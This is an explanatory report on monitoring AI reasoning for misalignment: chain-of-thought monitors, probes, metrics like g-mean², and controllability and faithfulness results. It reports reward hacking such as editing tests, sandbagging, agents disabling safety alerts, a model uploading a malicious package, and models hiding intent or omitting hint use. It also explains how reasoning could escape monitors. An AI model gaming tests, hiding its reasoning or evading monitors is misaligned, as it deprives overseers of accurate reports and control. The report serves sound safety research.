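# Monitoring AI reasoning for misalignment, and its limits when the reasoning cannot be read

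## Monitoring for misalignment and why models write their reasoning down

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. Developers try to catch this with a monitor, usually another model or a small classifier, that examines the model's activity and flags suspected misbehaviour. The models discussed here are large language models. They learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it, and companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. A model is called an agent when it carries out a task over many steps, issuing commands and reading the results.

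Developers cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, so any judgement of its alignment relies on proxies, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. Monitoring the model as it works is one such proxy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external deployments, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

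Much of this work relies on current models writing out their reasoning in more or less ordinary language before they act or answer. This text is called the chain of thought, or CoT. How much less a monitor can detect when the text becomes shorter, misleading or absent depends on what the monitor is looking for and why models write the text.

### Acts, intents and goals

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug that is making an automated test fail. The agent instead changes the answer the test expects, so the test passes but the bug remains.

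Training can produce this behaviour without anybody wanting it. In the usual set-up, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers collect bug reports and their fixes from public software projects, give the agent a project as it stood before the fix, and reward the agent if a set of tests passes at the end. Because the reward depends only on the tests, training reinforces whatever passes them, whether that is a real repair or a deleted test. Scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing what the developer intended is called reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks on which cheating was easy and observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

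A monitor could look for the act, the intent behind it, or a lasting misaligned goal. Here, the act is altering the test. It may have come from an intent, meaning a plan or reason, such as getting a pass without repairing anything. The model may or may not also have a misaligned goal that it carries from one task to the next, such as scoring well regardless of what the user wanted.

A model's action does not by itself establish its intent. A model that edits a test may be correcting it rather than cheating, since tests are sometimes wrong. OpenAI disclosed a more serious case, in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. This was harmful, but apparently the result of a misreading. An action can also be harmless in itself but done for a worrying reason. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can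 Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities.

Inferring a lasting goal is even harder than inferring intent. An agent that clearly meant to cheat on one test may have learned only a narrow habit in training, not a lasting goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reported that, after the incident with the alerts, OpenAI was still assessing whether its agents have a "propensity to evade misalignment monitoring". A clean record is also weak evidence that a model has no bad goal, since the model may go a long time without an occasion to act on one. OpenAI notes that rare failures can take prolonged observation to detect and that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

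### Where a monitor can look

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step typically updates each vector using the vectors at earlier positions, and a second step then transforms each vector separately. The vectors that come out of each layer are the model's activations. One run from the bottom of the stack to the top is a forward pass, and it normally produces one token. The software appends that token to the text, and the next forward pass starts again from the bottom with the longer text. Nearly all leading models use this design, which is called the transformer.

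A monitor can therefore examine the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or its internal activations. In the case of the altered test, the record of actions shows which file the agent opened, which line it changed, and that the test then passed. An investigator can also run tests that the agent never had access to, which reveal that the bug is still there. From this evidence alone, the investigator can only guess why the agent changed the test.

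The chain of thought may show the agent's motive. For example, the agent might have written that the real fix looked difficult and that changing the expected value would be quicker. However, *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, treats a phrase like "let me just make the test pass" only as supporting evidence. That seems right, since honest programmers say the same thing. In another case, from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent acknowledged a rule against modifying tests and then wrote a new file into the test folder. The text shows that the agent knew the rule, but not whether it thought adding a separate file was allowed.

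Activations offer evidence even when the agent writes nothing. Developers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, on examples of cheating and honest work, and the probe might then give a high score at the moment of the edit. But the probe doesn't explain the score, and the score's meaning depends on the training examples. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that combines these kinds of evidence, starting with probes and escalating through model-based reviewers and investigating agents to human responders.

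### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The chain of thought is unusual among these kinds of evidence because nothing obvious requires a model to explain itself in English. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose many authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives the main argument that something does. The argument depends on the direction in which information can move through a transformer.

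Information moves up through the stack of layers and, through attention, from earlier positions to later ones. It never moves down, so the lower layers at the next position can't use what the top layer computes at the current one. The only exception is the output token, which is fed back into the bottom layer as the next input.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 60 layers and needs at least one layer to follow each function call to the next, with no shortcuts. If the bug is 200 calls away from the failing test, the model cannot trace it in one forward pass. A longer prompt does not help, because extra positions add parallel computation, not more sequential steps. But if the model traces 40 calls and writes down where it got to, later passes can start from that note and use all 60 layers to continue. The chain of thought works as a scratchpad, or "working memory" in the paper's terms.

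Whether a model needs to write its reasoning down depends on the task's longest chain of steps in which each step uses the result of the one before. A transformer can do a vast amount of work in parallel in one pass, so a large task may not need written reasoning.

Theoretical work reached similar conclusions. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) treats each written token as a kind of recurrent state that the model can carry forward and build on. It finds that the model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but gains substantial power on sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to the length. Without any written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve, a class called TC⁰. The claim that written steps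 take it strictly beyond that class rests on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ differs from a larger class, NC¹, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) makes explicit. These results also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not settle how much a particular model can do in one pass.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) tried to quantify this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They broke the network's arithmetic into elementary operations on one or two numbers, such as a single addition or multiplication. The opaque serial depth is the longest chain of these operations between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with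 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the larger model's bound. An elementary operation is far smaller than a step of thought, and every layer uses many of them.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years across models with public weights. The argument is about standard transformers, and a different architecture can weaken it. One candidate is recurrent depth, which reuses layers before producing a token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses it.

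A model could in principle use English words as a private code, which would make its notes unreadable to people. The reason to expect otherwise is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text that humans wrote. A model that has learned to use words as people do tends to keep using them that way in its own notes, though Sheffield and colleagues allow that later training could still make the text illegible in practice.

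### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues draw two separate reasons for hope from this. The first is necessity, meaning that a model has to put some of its reasoning into the text when a task is hard enough. If the worst kinds of misbehaviour are hard tasks, signs of them should appear there. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, adds that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of their chain of thought even when told to.

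An agent may need long reasoning to find the bug, but it needs hardly any to change the test's expected value from 7 to 8. So when the agent announces that it is going to edit the test, propensity, the weaker of the two reasons, is probably why the monitor can see the plan. Necessity would more likely apply to a plan to copy the model's own weights to an outside server and avoid detection for weeks.

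On a hard task, a model may need written steps to reach its answer and still leave out a factor that influenced it. Bürger and colleagues found this with difficult medical diagnoses, using cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right answer without a chain of thought. They compared its answers with and without a given fact about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the chain of thought almost never mentioned either influence. The task was harmless and the models were openly available ones from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so the figures do not carry over directly to a frontier model concealing a harmful plan. Bürger and colleagues conjecture that monitoring becomes reliable once the factor itself takes many consecutive forward passes to process.

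Korbak and colleagues had already acknowledged that a chain of thought might contain only innocent-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations, so a benign text is not strong evidence of safety. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They could not tell how much existing monitors succeed because models need to write their reasoning down and how much because models tend to do so anyway. They also expect that more capable models, aware of the monitoring, might override this tendency and obscure whatever they still have to write. They base their recommendations to developers on this fragility.

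Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the signals available to it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes the two. The distinction matters because a chain of thought can omit most of the model's computation and still include the information a monitor needs.

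### Counting hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags. Imagine 10,000 coding sessions, in 100 of which the agent altered a test in order to cheat:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
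| Sessions with cheating | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is only 198 out of 9,900, or 2%, but 198 of the 278 flags are false alarms because harmless sessions outnumber the others by 99 to 1. Neither rate is enough to judge a monitor by itself, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Researchers therefore often use combined scores such as g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calculates by multiplying recall by the share of harmless cases left unflagged.

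Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured recall for human reviewers and an automated classifier. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and because every planted command was dangerous, these counts don't give a false positive rate.

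### Stopping an act or reviewing it afterwards

Anthropic's classifier checks each command before it runs. If it blocks one, the agent looks for another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the system goes back to asking for permission every time. A monitor placed like this can prevent harm, but its false alarms are more disruptive because each one interrupts legitimate work. Still, Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with a high false positive rate can be useful where the model can easily try again.

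Other monitors review an agent's actions only after it has taken them. OpenAI's model-based reviewer examines training runs and internal coding work at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Late review can still limit the damage if it is quick. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a model in training that reached the live internet in September 2026. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, while the run was still going, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

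For the altered test, later review is usually good enough, because somebody can restore the original file before the program ships. If the same agent had published the company's source code, the company would learn what had happened from a flag 15 minutes later, but the code would already be public.

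## How monitors read actions and written reasoning, and how their success is measured

### From transcript to flag

A text monitor is usually an ordinary language model. It receives the user's request and a transcript of the agent's tool calls and their results. Tool calls are the commands the agent uses to open files, run programs or search the web. In some designs, the transcript also includes the agent's chain of thought.

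The developer writes instructions telling the monitor what to look for and how to answer. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that judge an agent's planned steps, the monitor writes out its own reasoning, summarises its conclusion and ends with a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable, 0 means certainty that it did nothing suspicious, and 50 means complete uncertainty. The instructions also discourage round numbers, which is useful because if a hundred transcripts all score 70, the developer can't tell which to check first.

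A monitor flags a transcript only if its score exceeds a threshold. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes how to set one. The developer runs the monitor on harmless transcripts, decides how many false alarms the human reviewers can handle, and sets the threshold so that the monitor produces no more than that. With 1,000 harmless transcripts and a tolerated false positive rate of 1%, at most ten may score above the threshold. If the eleventh-highest score is 72, the threshold is 72, and every new transcript that scores higher goes to a human.

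Developers can compare monitors by their recall at the same false positive rate. A monitor flags a case when the score s exceeds a threshold q. The best monitor has the highest recall, P(s > q | misbehaviour), among those that keep the false positive rate, P(s > q | harmless), at or below a tolerated level α.

A monitor that only answers yes or no gives the developer no threshold to adjust. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a score from 1 to 10 worked significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms had to be rare. Monitors sometimes refuse to answer or fail to produce a valid score, and the researchers recorded a 5 in those cases. As a result, those transcripts go unflagged at any threshold of 5 or more.

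OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, shows how much a monitor's measured success depends on the threshold. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and humans mainly review the 3s and 4s. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that its staff had rated 3, and it gave a 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave a 3 or higher in only 69% of runs, but a 2 or higher in 98.2%.

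OpenAI also tested how the monitor handled misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe, by removing one category at a time from the instructions and rerunning the monitor on examples of that category. It still scored 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. So a new kind of misbehaviour would probably raise some suspicion, but often score too low for a human to review it. These figures may be optimistic, since the test set can only contain misbehaviour that somebody has recognised. OpenAI was developing further stages to pick out unusual cases among the lower scores.

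### Actions, reasoning or both

An action-only monitor receives the agent's tool calls and final output, a CoT-only monitor receives its chain of thought, and a full-context monitor receives everything. All three also receive the agent's inputs.

An action-only monitor has a good chance of catching the altered test, because the changed line is in the transcript. Sandbagging is much harder to catch, because a model that gives a wrong answer on purpose produces the same output as one that doesn't know the answer. Similarly, a model leaves no distinctive action when it chooses an answer because the user hinted at it, or agrees with a bad moral judgement to please the user. A researcher could still find the pattern by running the model many times with and without the hint, but one transcript of actions would not reveal it.

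In other cases the evidence is in the actions but hard to find. A bug that an agent planted on purpose might be one line among 10,000 and might look like an ordinary mistake.

CoT-only monitors have a different weakness. They have to guess what the agent finally did. In one of OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5, the agent answered a health question after receiving a piece of evidence, and the monitor had to judge whether the agent had used it. OpenAI found that the monitor sometimes raised a false alarm because the agent had considered the answer the evidence pointed to, even though it then gave a different one. Telling the monitor to work out the likely final answer first helped only a little.

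In principle, a full-context monitor avoids both problems. Researchers still test narrower monitors to learn how much each kind of evidence contributes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compared monitors that all used GPT-5 Thinking and differed only in what they could read. The monitors that could read the chain of thought, alone or with everything else, were substantially more informative than the one that could read only actions.

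### An early result with coding agents

Much of the early optimism about reading the chain of thought came from work that Bowen Baker and five colleagues published in March 2025. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how they monitored a reasoning model, in the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, during training. In each task, the model received a partly written software project and had to make it pass all of its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual parts of a program. The model alternated between writing its reasoning and viewing or editing files.

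During training, the agent discovered two reward hacks that worked in nearly all the environments. The rate of hacking rose sharply each time, then fell after the team noticed and fixed the bug that had made the hack possible. The agent often wrote "Let's hack" outright. In one case, it wrote that it could skip all the tests by defining a certain function, then added the function to the project's test settings.

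The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, with a simple prompt. One version received only the agent's actions, such as its edits and commands. The other, which OpenAI called the CoT monitor and this report calls a full-context monitor, also received the chain of thought. The full-context monitor caught many hacks that the action-only monitor missed, and missed almost none that the action-only monitor caught. OpenAI concluded that the monitor was "far more effective" with the chain of thought. The comparison leaves out hacks that both monitors missed, so it is better evidence of the gap in recall than of either monitor's recall.

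This early result comes from one company's models on one kind of task. The agent's cheating was probably also easier for the monitor to catch because the same two hacks recurred in nearly every environment, rather than a wide variety. The candour was fragile, since penalising the agent for incriminating thoughts taught it to hide its intent and keep cheating.

Monitoring worked much less well in a later experiment. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on rewards that did not match what the developer wanted, then tested whether a monitor could recognise the resulting hacking from the chain of thought. It mostly could not, and its biggest failures were missed hacks rather than false alarms. The monitor did better when the agent wrote at length and drafted its solution in the chain of thought, because the monitor could then check the draft.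 Even a stronger monitor can't find information that the agent did not write down, and replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna raised two combined scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### One number for hits and false alarms

Most of this research reports results as g-mean², the true positive rate (recall) multiplied by the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate). If a monitor flags 80% of the misbehaviour and 10% of the harmless activity, its g-mean² is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. The g-mean is the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product.

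The score is a monitor's recall multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. A monitor that flags half of all transcripts at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.25 is no better than chance.

However, g-mean² gives the two rates equal weight, and in practice they are rarely equally important. In the earlier example of 10,000 coding sessions, the monitor had a recall of 80% and a true negative rate of 98%, which gives a g-mean² of 0.784. A monitor with those rates swapped would have the same score. But a team with two reviewers would not consider the two monitors equivalent, because the swapped one would catch 98 of the 100 cheating sessions instead of 80 and raise 1,980 false alarms instead of 198.

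### Three ways to test monitorability

To measure how well a monitor works, researchers need cases in which they already know what the agent did and, more difficult, why it did it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which accompanied the paper *Monitoring Monitorability* by Melody Guan and colleagues, presented 13 evaluations in 24 environments and grouped them into three types. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) reran six of these evaluations on twelve models in *The First Few Tokens Matter* and described the tasks in detail.

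In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's input and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behaviour. For example, they ask the agent a difficult science question with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint makes the agent more likely to choose the hinted answer, the monitor should find signs of the hint's influence in the chain of thought.

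In a process test, experts first list the valid ways to solve a problem. One test uses physics questions that can only be solved with particular theorems. The monitor reads the chain of thought and names the theorems the agent applied. It succeeds if it identifies one complete route to the solution.

In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts something about the agent's final output. In one test, researchers give the agent a question about a chart but remove the image. A separate grader checks whether the agent admitted that the chart was missing or bluffed. The monitor has to predict which from the agent's reasoning alone.

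Intervention tests need an extra step in the scoring, because some agents would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose the agent chooses answer C in 20 out of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 out of 100 with it. Then the hint accounts for only about 30 of the 50, and it would be unfair to expect the monitor to flag all of them. *OwlSight* (2026) sets out the formula that Guan and colleagues used. It divides the share of these answers that the monitor flagged by the share that the hint can account for, and caps the result at 1:

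adjusted recall = min(1, share flagged ÷ ((P₁ − P₀) / P₁))

Here P₁ is the rate at which the model answers C with the hint, and P₀ is the rate without it. If the monitor flags 24 of the 50 answers, or 48%, its adjusted recall is 0.48 ÷ 0.6 = 0.8. The overall true negative rate is the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the hint. If both are 0.9, the final score is again 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

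The formula can overstate the monitor's recall. It assumes that the hint caused every flagged answer, but an agent that would have chosen C anyway might also mention that the hint agrees with it, and be flagged. In the worst case, 20 of the 24 flagged answers are of this kind. The monitor would then have caught only 4 of the 30 answers the hint caused, or 13%, but the formula would still give 80%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the adjusted figure is an upper bound on the recall researchers care about, and derives a lower bound to report beside it.

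### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

The clearest finding from OpenAI's evaluations was that agents are easier to monitor when they reason for longer. OpenAI also found most leading reasoning models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought worked much better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Scruples, a test in which a user nudges the agent towards a wrong moral judgement, was one exception, with very low monitorability.

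Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, might make reasoning harder to monitor. A developer who limits the length of the reasoning rewards the model for writing less, and a model might also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards. OpenAI checked two of its large training runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This evidence comes from only two runs at one company, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs could turn out differently.

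Model size may affect monitoring in two opposing ways. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations and needs to write less. But a small model may be too weak to make good use of a chain of thought. To study this, OpenAI pretrained a family of models using amounts of computation that spanned a hundredfold range. It then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks and compared them at several levels of reasoning effort.

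OpenAI found that a small model that reasoned at length could roughly match the ability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the small model takes more computation per answer and may slightly reduce performance, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. The small model may be easier to monitor because it has to write out intermediate steps that the large one can handle in a forward pass. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. OpenAI also measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the extra time that users would wait.

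OpenAI also varied how hard the monitor reasoned. Detection improved with more effort, and improved faster when the monitor could read the chain of thought. To get more evidence, OpenAI asked the agent a question after it had finished, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The agent disclosed less in its answer than in the new chain of thought it wrote while preparing that answer, so the answer improved detection less. The method is appealing because a developer can reserve it for suspicious cases, but OpenAI had tried just a few kinds of question and called the results preliminary.

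### When the test is wrong

A drop in a monitorability score could mean that models have started hiding things, or that the test is flawed. OpenAI faced this ambiguity with its sandbagging evaluation, which gives the agent an incentive to answer questions incorrectly. The score fell late in one reinforcement learning run, and it looked as though the model had become better at hiding that it was underperforming.

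In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues traced the fall to noise (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). They had sampled each question 30 times with the incentive and 30 times without it, and kept every question on which the agent gave more wrong answers with the incentive. But even when an incentive has no effect, chance produces a difference in the expected direction about half the time. Late in the run the incentive had almost no effect, so the monitor was mostly being tested on detecting sandbagging that had not happened. When the researchers read samples, they saw that many of the wrong answers were not the ones the incentive favored.

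Their new method uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to check whether a question's effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and the other 12 to calculate the score. If the same runs were used for both, the chance results that helped a question qualify would also inflate its measured effect. With the new filter, too few questions qualified after about step 600 of training, so OpenAI would report no score there instead of a misleading drop. It withholds an intervention result when fewer than 10% of the questions show a positive effect.

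The April release also published code for calculating g-mean² and most of the evaluations, except some that use private or restricted data. Other developers can now run the same tests on their own models. OpenAI recalculated the results in its earlier system cards and promised to report the monitorability of future leading models as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring.

Better statistics do not help if the labels used to score a monitor are wrong. GPT-5.4 Thinking seemed to do badly on a test called Memory, in which a stored fact about the user may influence the agent's advice. OpenAI read the apparent false alarms and found many cases in which the agent had clearly considered the stored fact and the monitor had correctly flagged this. They counted as false alarms because a separate grader had judged that the final advice was unaffected. On another test, Anti-Scheming, the monitor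 checked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the grader checked for something more specific. OpenAI dropped both tests until it could improve them.

GPT-5.5 also had a regression that OpenAI judged genuine, on a test in which a patient suggests a diagnosis. The agent wrote about the suggestion warily, often raising the possibility that it was a trap, and did not appear to use it as evidence. The monitor reasonably concluded that the suggestion had played no part. But across many runs, the agent was more likely to give a diagnosis when the patient had suggested it.

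### Can a model control what it writes?

A monitor that works today could fail if models learned to change their reasoning when they know someone is reading it. This is hard to test directly. As Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, current models seem to have little motive to evade a monitor, and when researchers give a model a motive, it may still fail to evade the monitor because it is unreliable or because it honestly reports what it is doing. So they measured something simpler, CoT controllability, which is whether a model can change its chain of thought when a user tells it to.

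The CoT-Control benchmark contains 14,076 tasks. Each combines a problem from an established test with an instruction about the model's written reasoning. Some instructions require the model to leave something out, such as the word "chromosome" when solving a genetics problem. Others require it to add something, such as a given word after every sentence, or to change its style, such as by using only lowercase letters.

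The models were very bad at following instructions about their chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its final output. The models often understood the instructions but still failed to follow them. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already used it, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times.

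Reports of the highest score differ. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4%, while The Decoder reports a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two are probably compatible, because OpenAI's range covers only current frontier models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old by then. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that Anthropic's earlier models scored higher because their training had put pressure on the chain of thought.

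Larger models were somewhat more controllable, while longer reasoning, harder problems and more reinforcement learning all made models less controllable. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling a model that somebody was monitoring it raised its controllability score by up to four percentage points. Automatic search found prompts that made models more controllable, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

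OpenAI now publishes controllability scores in its system cards, broken down by the length of the reasoning. At 50,000 characters, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.5%. In the previous card, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 0.2% at 10,000 characters, which reverses the order of those two models. All three models nearly always fail, and this matters more than their ranking, which means little when the scores are so close to zero.

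### Why controllability is only a proxy

Chen and colleagues argue that low controllability is reassuring because the tasks are so easy. If a model can't avoid a single word, it seems unlikely to be able to pursue a secret plan over hundreds of steps while writing a convincing innocent account of what it is doing. This argument has some force, but it assumes that avoiding a word and hiding a plan draw on the same ability.

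Van Deventer and colleagues found that when models fail to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, much of the failure happens at the first word. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, almost always begin their reasoning with "Okay", which already breaks an instruction to write in capitals or in Spanish. When the researchers blocked the usual openings, Qwen's average compliance rose from 8% to 25%, and adding examples to the prompt raised it to 49%. The benchmark could therefore understate the kind of control that matters for monitoring, because a model that wants to mislead a monitor can begin with "Okay" as usual and leave out or invent something later.

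They also compared twelve models on both kinds of test and found no consistent relationship between how controllable a model was and how hard it was to monitor. On the physics questions, models that were better at adding text or changing style were easier to monitor, with rank correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at leaving things out were harder to monitor, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.37. But on Scruples, every kind of controllability was associated with easier monitoring. Twelve models are too few to establish any of these patterns firmly, and many of the monitorability scores were bunched near the top or bottom of the scale. The negative correlations for leaving things out are the most worrying, since omission is closest to what a deceptive model would do. Developers should at least report that ability separately.

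Low controllability scores may also be easy to raise. In *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave four open models a small amount of extra training (fine-tuning) on examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average controllability on a different kind of instruction rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but a developer could produce a similar change by accident while training a model to be generally more obedient.

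A reader commenting on Chen and colleagues' post proposed a more direct measure, which is how often models succeed in SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. The reader gave success rates of 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.6% for the later Claude Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues agreed that such a test would be useful. They also pointed out that their own benchmark has a gap, because a model might do a purely computational side task, such as working out a sum, entirely in its activations, leaving nothing in the text to control.

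## Why written reasoning can leave out what matters

A model can leave something important out of its chain of thought without trying to hide anything. Ordinary training rewards a correct answer or a passing test, so the model learns to write whatever helps it achieve that result. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as reusing notes that the model wrote to solve a problem. Those notes may not contain any evidence of misbehaviour.

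### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A faithful chain of thought may not give a monitor enough information to detect misbehavior, although an incomplete one can. Suppose the agent that altered the test had written only that the test expects 7, the program returns 8, and the expected value should therefore be 8. Each step might accurately reflect the model's computation, but the monitor could not tell whether the agent was cheating or correcting a mistake in the test.

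Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness is not evidence of monitorability, or vice versa. In one of their case studies, the open model DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws. The researchers trained a probe to detect whether its reasoning had identified a vulnerability, then removed the matching component from the model's activations. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random component. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this is only modest evidence that the written step reflected something the model was using.

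They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program overflow its memory. The jury accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the jury failed to use evidence it had. The jury was judging technical soundness, so its score is weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch misconduct. But the result is a good reason not to assume that the reasoning was unfaithful whenever a monitor fails.

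In the other case study, a monitor correctly identified when an authority's supposed opinion had changed a model's answer. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven kinds of analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism inside the model. The monitor's success is therefore not evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

The same ambiguity came up when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, during a misconfigured cybersecurity test. Anthropic found that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. These statements could have been an accurate record of a bad inference or a convenient excuse. A monitor that accepted the stated belief would have taken the upload for a harmless exercise, but checking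 the belief against the agent's surroundings would have given it good reason to raise an alarm.

### Anthropic's hint experiments

The best-known measurements of faithfulness come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

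Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reran the experiment in 2026, lists the wording of the six kinds of hint. In one, the user says they think the answer is A. In another, the prompt includes leaked grading code that accepts only A. The other four are metadata listing the answer, a black square beside the right option in ten worked examples, a scripted earlier reply in which the model chose A, and a message telling the model it has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

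*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers improved these rates modestly and then stopped helping. The most worrying result is that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit the hints for reward, a form of reward hacking, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

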